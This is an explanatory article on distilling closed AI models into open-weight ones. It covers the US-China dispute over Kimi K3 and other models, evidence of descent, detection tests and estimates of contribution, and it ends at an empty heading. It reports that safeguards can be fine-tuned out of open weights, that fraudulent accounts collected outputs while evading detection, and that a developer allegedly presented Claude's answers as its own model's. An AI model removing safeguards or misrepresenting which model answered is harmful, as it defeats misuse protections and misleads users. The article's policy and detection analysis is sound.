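# Open-weight models derived from closed ones: whether they are too dangerous to release freely, and how a restriction would work

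## What it means to build an open model on a closed one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it only through the owner's service. Some developers build open-weight models partly from closed ones, usually by training them on text that a closed model generated. Since January 2025 American AI companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of doing this without permission, and in July 2026 US officials reportedly considered barring American firms from using Chinese open models.

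Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, argues that open models built on closed ones have powerful abilities without the original models' protections. Open-source advocates answer that nobody has proved the danger, that open release does a great deal of good, and that deriving a model from a closed one is no reason to restrict it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code for combining them with the input. Given a piece of text, the program computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI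 world with frontier-level results* (2026).

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. Anyone who holds the weights therefore holds the model itself, while the user of a closed model sees only the text that goes into and comes out of a hidden procedure, which may include several models and filters.

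Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, and he classes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight only. People can dispute whether an open-weight model was built on a closed one largely because the download contains the trained weights but no record of the texts that produced them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it can do or how it behaves. A freshly trained model is what Willison (2023) calls a "sentence completion engine", as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good responses turns it into an assistant.

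Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs can include more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers who had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, create tens of thousands of practice tasks, or grade responses against a rubric to guide another model's training. In the same post, Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

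Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks a contract or an access rule. Providers' terms of service often forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The training works the same way whether or not the teacher model's owner has agreed to it, though critics call unauthorised distillation "illicit" or an "attack".

### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

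Developers put protections against misuse in two places. They build some into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse requests such as one for help with a biological weapon. The rest run outside the model on the provider's servers, where the provider filters prompts and answers, monitors for suspicious customers, and can close their accounts.

A developer cannot enforce protections that sit outside the model once the weights are published. It can release a filter with the weights, such as the guard models described in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which check prompts for malicious intent and responses for safety violations. But anyone running the model on their own hardware can leave the filter off. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight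 AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that this works on any model with enough data and training, so a developer can only hope to make it burdensome.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

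A student model could inherit only part of this protection from its teacher, because distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's outputs. That excludes filters, monitoring and account bans. Refusals could carry over if the student's developer left them in the training data, and the developer could also add its own. Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain safeguards. This is a plausible prediction about how those developers behave, but distillation doesn't guarantee that safeguards will be lost. Inherited refusals matter less in an open-weight student, since anyone who downloads it can remove them, along with any the developer added. Missing safeguards are a problem with open weights generally, whereas distilling a closed model might add ability, sooner or more cheaply than the developer could have managed alone.

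### Alpaca

The practice predates the dispute with China. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described how a Stanford group made an assistant for under $600. The group wanted a model for academic research that behaved like OpenAI's closed text-davinci-003. They started with the smallest practical base model available, a seven-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, which could complete text but had not been tuned to follow instructions.

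Alpaca's developers started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003 and had it produce more, until they had 52,000 pairs. OpenAI charged less than $500 for this. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the results to make Alpaca took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100 at ordinary cloud prices. Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

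That near-tie makes Alpaca look somewhat better than it was. Taori and colleagues said that the test was limited in scale and variety, and they found that Alpaca often made things up (it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania). The $600 also leaves out whatever Meta had spent on LLaMA.

The group forbade commercial use for three reasons that anticipate most of the later argument: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. They put up a public demo behind a content filter that ran on OpenAI's moderation service. They later took down the demo, which was the only copy with a filter, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies and saying that the demo had mostly served its purpose. But they had published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe on the first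 day, and had acknowledged then that people who trained their own version could get round the protections.

### Four routes of descent

A developer can train on a closed model's outputs, as the Alpaca group did, without breaking into the company's systems or obtaining the model's weights. The developer needs access to the service, a base model of its own and the computing power to train it.

Leaked or stolen weights are different because whoever gets them has the closed model itself, with all its abilities and any refusals its owner trained into it, and lacks only the safeguards that run outside the model. The public accusations against Chinese laboratories in this dispute concern the use of outputs and do not allege that anyone took weights.

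Some open models are built on weights that the owner has published under a restrictive licence. Alpaca is also in this group, because it was built on LLaMA. Among the current examples Lambert lists, the Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the running model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold, and the Llama 4 licence requires developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they derive from it. Courts have tested few of these conditions. A developer who ignores one may owe money, but the breach by itself gives the public little it didn't already have, because the original was already free to download.

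A developer can also train on a model that is itself derived. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, and if K2.5 was one of the models that benefited, then Inkling descends indirectly from Claude, even if Thinking Machines never sent Claude a prompt. Any rule about derived models therefore has to specify how many generations back it applies and which methods of derivation it covers. A defence bill before the US Senate, summarised in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), covers most of these methods by defining the "derivative models" of restricted Chinese systems to include both models with altered weights and models trained by distillation.

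The present dispute is mostly about training on closed models' outputs, and about the further models that people then train on the results.

### The dispute from January 2025 to November 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. On 29 January an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence of the distillation. Semafor reported that Sacks called theft "possible" and offered no further evidence.

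Anthropic made the next large accusation on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities on an industrial scale. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the accusation in a memo against foreign exploitation of American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

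On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, claiming performance close to the best American models but conceding that it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the idea of a ban on Chinese models was gaining support inside the administration, where officials had killed several such plans the year before. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had already written that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

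On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, and of building an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted that he gave no details of how the government knew. In the same statement, he defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the prospect of sanctions. OpenAI did not make a similar accusation at this stage. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 was not yet an open-weight model when Park (2026) covered the accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*,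 as the release of its weights was still four days away.

The industry responded on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by early August. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the letter names neither China nor Moonshot. The signatories defended distillation as a common technique, but did not defend what Kratsios said Moonshot had done. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, and asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

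Many of these companies had money at stake. Forlini pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and that firms such as Replit, which build products on other companies' models, benefit when those models are cheap.

On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by publishing the company's position on open weights. The same day, a commerce ministry spokesperson in Beijing replied that the American charges lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

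The administration then backed off, at least for a while. Senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In mid-October Zhou wrote that Washington had still not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on a trade blacklist over the allegations.

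Technical defences may have had more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The claim rests on one anonymous source, but one would expect such a delay if Z.ai had been relying on the outputs of American models.

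### What Anthropic said in February and in July

In February Anthropic's main worry about distillation was that foreign laboratories would feed unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It added that "this risk multiplies" if the developers open-source the distilled models, because the capabilities then spread beyond any government's control.

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei gave openness much less weight. He acknowledged that many of the companies that distil American models publish their weights, but called that "far less relevant" than the backing of an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. On this view, the most dangerous model might be one kept within the Chinese military. He also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

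The February and July posts do not contradict each other. The February post does not call for a ban, and the July one still says that open weights potentially carry a higher risk of misuse, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But Amodei ranks this risk second, behind the threat from authoritarian governments, and wants testing to establish whether open models do pose the extra risk. The emphasis shifted at a convenient time, three days after the industry letter and amid accusations by Sacks and others that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business.

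According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times. The report and Amodei's denial can both be true, since a company can lobby against particular Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights in general.

If state backing is the real danger, barring American businesses from using a downloadable model achieves almost nothing, as Amodei himself argues in opposing a ban. It would be more useful to cut off chips and access to the closed teacher model. If the danger is that capabilities spread to anyone who wants them, the release of the weights is what matters, whether or not the model was derived from a closed one.

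### The questions in order

A regulator, a laboratory or a hosting platform that has to decide about a particular model needs answers to the following.

1. Does the model descend from a closed one, and by which route? A rival's accusation does not settle this.
2. How much did the closed model contribute? Some students owe their teacher a manner of answering, others perhaps a real advance in ability.
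3. Is the model dangerous once somebody has removed its refusals?
4. Does free release add to the harm people could already do with existing models and other tools, and is the addition large enough to outweigh the benefits?
5. Should the model's origin count at all, given that an independently built model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous?
6. Could some measure short of withholding the weights reduce the danger enough?
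7. Which law would permit a restriction, and on whom would it fall: the developer, the platform or the people who download the model?
8. Could anyone enforce it after the first copies have gone out?

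## Establishing that a released model descends from a closed one

To build a model on Claude's outputs, a developer has to collect them and then train on them. Collecting leaves records on Anthropic's servers, while training may leave statistical traces in the new model's weights. Evidence of one step does not prove the other. A developer could collect a million answers and use them only for comparison with its own model, or drop them before the final training run. A model could also carry clear traces of Claude even if its developer never opened an account, because it was trained on web pages full of Claude's writing or on the outputs of a third model that had learned from Claude.

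Most of the public evidence against the Chinese developers concerns collecting.

### Provider records

A provider's records are the best evidence that somebody collected outputs. The provider can see which accounts sent which prompts, when, from which network addresses and how they paid. A single request for a carefully reasoned data analysis looks ordinary, but according to Anthropic, a campaign to collect outputs becomes apparent when variations on one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

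In its February 2026 post, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that data attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against the company's published product plans. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

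The numbers grew in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, though the periods it covers differ too much to rank them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February post | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July 2026) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July 2026) |
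| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. During one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already harvested. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, saving at least some for training.

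The weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic holds the logs, analysed them itself and competes with the companies it accuses. It wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains only totals, descriptions and one approximate sample prompt, so readers have to take the attribution on trust. A court or regulator could ask to see the logs in confidence.

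Provider records also usually don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the server. The September report nonetheless says that Alibaba turned Claude's written-out reasoning into training examples and distilled it into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It does not explain how Anthropic knows this. One possible explanation comes from the SenseTime case, in which the laboratory used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A developer that uses a closed model this way lets the provider see part of the training. Logs of that work would be far better evidence than any count of exchanges, if Anthropic let outsiders examine them.

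### Intelligence findings

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the government's most detailed public account of the practice.

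The advisory names both the models that were allegedly distilled and the models trained on their output. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Grok 4 to generate training data for R1 and another model, and that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also criticized DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data.

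They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". China rejected the charges the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

It is unclear how much the advisory adds to what Anthropic had already said. Intelligence agencies can learn things that a provider cannot, for instance by intercepting messages between a laboratory's staff, and such a source could show what went into a training run. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies behind the advisory had one. Neither CyberScoop nor The Next Web mentions any published logs, internal documents or tests of released weights. The advisory also may not be independent of the companies. Anthropic said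 in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the government's findings may have come from Anthropic.

### Traces in the model

Open weights make it easier to look for evidence of the training itself, because an auditor can calculate the probability the suspect model assigns to any text.

A watermark would be the best trace to find. The provider uses a secret key to bias its model's choice among nearly interchangeable words, too slightly for readers to notice, and a student model trained on enough of the text picks up the bias. An auditor who has the key can then check whether the suspect model's word choices fit that key better than they fit unused keys. The main advantage is that the auditor can set the rate of false accusations in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this with 100 keys and 65 combinations of an innocent model and a randomness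 setting, and the measured rates matched the chosen ones.

A watermark has to be in the closed model's text before the student model's developer collects it, so a provider cannot add one after becoming suspicious. Rawat, Chen and colleagues note in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) that further training can often weaken or remove the watermark. Anthropic's February post does not list a watermark among its grounds for attribution.

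Statistical tests look for traces that the teacher's owner never planted. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, trained small Llama models either on the worked reasoning of a Qwen teacher or on ordinary reference answers. A single example gave no indication of which kind of model had produced it, but pooling the signal over a whole set of examples separated populations of 50 models without error.

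The method depends on training many comparison models, some distilled and some independent, to learn what each kind looks like. That is affordable for models with three billion weights, but hardly anyone could do it for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The comparison models also have to be trained much as the suspect model was. When a developer had paraphrased the teacher's text before training on it, the auditor needed comparison models trained on paraphrases too.

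Similarity alone between two models' answers is much weaker evidence. Rawat and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from four candidates by the overlap in wording. The method was right every time for Llama 3.3, a third of the time for Qwen3-8B, and never for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Two models may write alike because they learned from the same web pages or the same third model, or because a piece of algebra can be set out in only a limited number of ways.

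A peculiar habit is more informative than general resemblance. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters from outside the basic keyboard set, and students inherit this. On the measure that Rawat and colleagues devised, four students of o1 scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while the highest score among nine models with no expected link to o1 was 0.037. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.937. That fits OpenAI's suspicion of January 2025, though the researchers used only 100 maths problems and a much older DeepSeek model for comparison, and they regard the habit as a cue that cannot stand alone. (One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research.)

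A model calling itself by another model's name is the weakest evidence of descent, though people often cite it. Public text contains many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, so a model can learn the name without deliberate distillation. A careful distiller can also filter the name out. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude, a "Kimi" that introduced itself as Claude on Moonshot's website might have been Claude. Anyone testing for descent should therefore run the downloaded weights on their own machine.

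### A detection test step by step

Rawat and colleagues built their test around the change between an earlier version of a model and a later one. It goes like this.

1. The auditor takes about 200 public problems and has every candidate teacher answer them.
2. For each answer, the auditor measures how surprising the text is to the suspect model. The measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each successive fragment of text, so a low number means that the model finds the text natural. The auditor then measures the same thing for an earlier version of the suspect.
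3. The auditor subtracts the suspect's number from the earlier version's. Suppose an answer by teacher A scores 1.3 under the old version and 0.9 under the new one. The difference of 0.4 means that the model has moved towards A's way of writing.
4. The auditor averages these differences for each teacher and takes the gap between the highest average and the next highest. A real teacher ought to stand well clear of the others.
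5. The auditor compares the gap with a threshold, which comes from models whose parentage is known. The test calls the suspect distilled only if the gap is significantly above the threshold on two separate sets of problems and the same teacher comes first on both.

The method's accuracy depends mostly on the subtraction in step 3. Without it, the score favours whichever teacher writes text that is easy for any model to predict, and the method never identified the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b.

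The researchers tried the test on 19 students that they had distilled from three teachers. When the true teacher was known to be among four candidates, the test picked it for all 19 students. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough for the test to rank the true teacher first.

A regulator has a harder problem, because the true teacher may not be on the list. In this setting, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two teachers that write out long reasoning but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not. To count false positives, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, so that any match was wrong. The test produced no matches in 19 attempts when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but it produced 5 when they set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question.

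It did well on models made by other people. It detected six of the seven models whose developers had openly trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it made no false detections once R1 was removed from the list.

When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the rate of correct identification fell from 100% to zero. Closed models commonly show users only a summary of their reasoning or none of it, so an outside auditor testing whether a model descends from Claude would face the same problem. Anthropic has the full reasoning and could run the test, but as the accuser it would not be an independent tester.

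Mixed ancestry makes the results harder to interpret. The test assumes one teacher, and Rawat and colleagues do not know which model it would identify as the teacher if a second model had rewritten the first one's outputs. They also tried it on OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, which came out closest to two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. A less careful auditor could have reported that OpenAI's model was copied from a Chinese one, but Rawat and colleagues call the result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version to compare with and because R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1.

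### What a positive result is worth

Even a much better test can mislead if few of the models it examines are derived. Suppose a test catches 80% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it is applied to 10,000 models and 10% of them are derived, it flags 800 of the 1,000 derived models and 90 of the 9,000 others, so about 90% of its flags are correct. In the table below, the test stays the same and only the share of derived models changes.

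| Share of the 10,000 models that are derived | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

A hosting platform that scanned every upload for descent from one closed model could easily fall near the bottom of that table, where most of the developers it accused would be innocent.

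No real test has yet been shown to have a false-positive rate as low as 1%. A test with no false positives in 19 attempts could still have a true rate of nearly 15%, and an auditor would need to test about 300 non-derived models without a false positive to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%. If a tenth of the models tested were derived, and Rawat and colleagues' test flagged non-derived models in general as often as it misfired on an unfamiliar teacher, only about 22% of its positive results would be correct.

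A flag is more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect a model. If provider records put the chance that a model is derived at 50%, a flag from the hypothetical test raises it to about 99%. A platform or regulator would therefore do better to use these tests to check specific accusations than to screen every model.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3 when he accused Moonshot on 22 July, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Several AI experts complained about this on X the next day, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). They added that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. That matters for the charge of theft, but not for whether K3 descends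 from Claude.

In reply, Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he wrote. Nathan Lambert also objected that the dates do not fit.

The dates rule out Fable as the main source of K3, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. But a developer can spend months on a base model and then fine-tune it on a new teacher's outputs near the end. Xian's chronology is also incomplete. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June and shut off access for everyone soon afterwards, when the Commerce Department put the model under export controls. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates K3's release to 16 July. These corrections add only a few days, which leaves room for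 some late training on Fable but is no evidence that it took place.

Anthropic's own September report casts more doubt on the White House's claim than the timing does. Its account of Moonshot names Opus, an older line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable. The report says that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and this seems to be Zhipu's, since Zhipu tried Fable and gave up. Yet the government advisory of the same month lists Fable 5 among the models Moonshot distilled. Neither document resolves the discrepancy, but they could both be right if the agencies had sources that Anthropic lacked, or if Moonshot bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Fable, a trade that Anthropic says exists.

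The broader claim that K3 derives partly from Claude is better supported. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and says Moonshot built software to turn Claude's reasoning into training data. The timing fits K3, but Anthropic does not name K3 as the product, whereas it named three versions of Qwen. If Anthropic has reported its logs honestly, K3 probably descends from Claude to some degree. The claim that it descends from Fable in particular depends on the government's word.

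An independent auditor could get better evidence, because K3's weights are public. Anthropic could give the auditor the full reasoning from Opus and Fable, in confidence, for a test like Rawat and colleagues'. The result might still be hard to interpret. The natural comparison is with an earlier Kimi model, and if Moonshot had trained that one on Claude too, the test would detect only what K3 added. The test also assumes a single teacher, so having eighteen could make the result harder to interpret.

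The logs might also help when combined with the method in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), which tries to identify the questions a developer used when distilling a model. On one data set, the method gave a question from the training data a higher score than an unused question about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable for any single question, but Anthropic has millions of prompts that it attributes to Moonshot. An auditor could compare K3's scores on a large sample of those prompts with its scores on similar questions that Moonshot never sent. A consistent difference would connect the collected outputs to the released weights.

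## Measuring how much the closed model contributed

Even if an audit connected Claude's outputs to K3's weights, it would not establish how much K3 had gained from them. That amount varies among derived models. Alpaca learned to behave like an assistant almost entirely from OpenAI's model. Inkling probably gained much less from Kimi K2.5. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base independently and used K2.5's outputs only to start fine-tuning it.

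The gain depends partly on whether the developer uses the teacher's probabilities, its text, its grades or the practice problems it writes.

### Probabilities and text

Write $p_t(w)$ for the probability that the student gives to token $w$ (a word or a fragment of one) at position $t$, and $x_t$ for the token that actually comes next. Over a text of $T$ tokens, ordinary training tries to lower

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(x_t)$$

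which is the same average surprise that Rawat and colleagues measured in their detection test.

In classic distillation the student also has the teacher's probability $q_t(w)$ for every token in the vocabulary, and training tries to close the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} q_t(w)\,\log\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)}$$

The matching loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often combine it with the text loss. For example, in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) minimised $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{text}} + \alpha L_{\text{match}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how closely the student follows the teacher.

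Suppose that after the words "The capital of Tanzania is", the teacher gives Dodoma 70%, Dar es Salaam 20% and everything else 10%, while the student gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. The inner sum is about 0.37, and this one example contains the whole correction to the student's probabilities.

A customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot train this way because, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the service does not return the necessary probabilities. The customer has to treat the teacher's answers as ordinary text and use the first formula. Each answer would contain only one of the cities, and two times in ten it would be the wrong city. With unlimited samples from the teacher, both methods would push the student in the same direction, but in a real data set each token gives the student much less information than the probabilities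 would.

### Grades and practice problems

The other two uses belong to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can grade a sum, but it cannot judge whether an entire codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives this example. For work like that, the developer can use a stronger model as the grader. The student then trains on its own text, and only the scores come from the teacher.

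Lambert doubts that grading adds much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that such graders are messy in practice and that Chinese laboratories could not afford to run a model like Fable as a grader. He had already said that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some of which involved grading, were too few to have more than a negligible effect.

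A teacher can also write the tasks, and Anthropic reported that Claude was used this way. A useful task comes with a way of checking the answer, such as tests that a finished program must pass, and Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Counting the teacher's tokens understates this kind of help. If Claude wrote 50,000 tasks of 1,000 tokens each, it would produce only 50 million tokens, but a student that made eight attempts at each task, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, would train on 4 billion tokens of its own.

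### Moonshot's exchanges in tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so estimating the amount of text requires assuming how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February would total 17 billion tokens. Models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they are trained on much of the public internet. If Moonshot's pretraining set had 15 trillion tokens (also an assumption), the exchanges would equal about 0.1% of it.

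Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic's September report raised the number of exchanges to 23 million for May to July alone. The table shows how much the result changes.

| Exchanges | At 5,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | 17 billion (0.1%) | 34 billion (0.2%) | 85 billion (0.6%) |
| 23 million | 115 billion (0.8%) | 230 billion (1.5%) | 575 billion (3.8%) |

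These are upper limits for each assumed length, since Moonshot need not have trained on everything it collected.

Fine-tuning data is a better comparison than pretraining data, because developers mostly use a teacher's text in fine-tuning, where data sets are far smaller. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, a fully open American model, and CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek's R1. The 17 billion tokens, though a tiny share of pretraining data, could make up most of a fine-tuning set.

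However, CNAS overstates this comparison. It says that a third of the tokens taken by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude", but the figures it uses give a ratio of between 8 and 21. The three companies also did not take equal shares. Even on Lambert's highest assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than in the R1 set.

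A small amount of fine-tuning data can also determine how well later reinforcement learning works. Suppose the student model makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, they all score the same and there is nothing to reinforce. A student with a 1% chance of success per attempt will solve a problem at least once in about 8% of batches of eight. If copying a teacher's solutions raises that chance to 10%, the student will succeed at least once in about 57% of batches, which gives it far more to learn from.

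Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a teacher's data help in this way but denies that they are essential. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to start from, and it succeeded, if less efficiently. (Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs.)

### Experiments with and without a teacher

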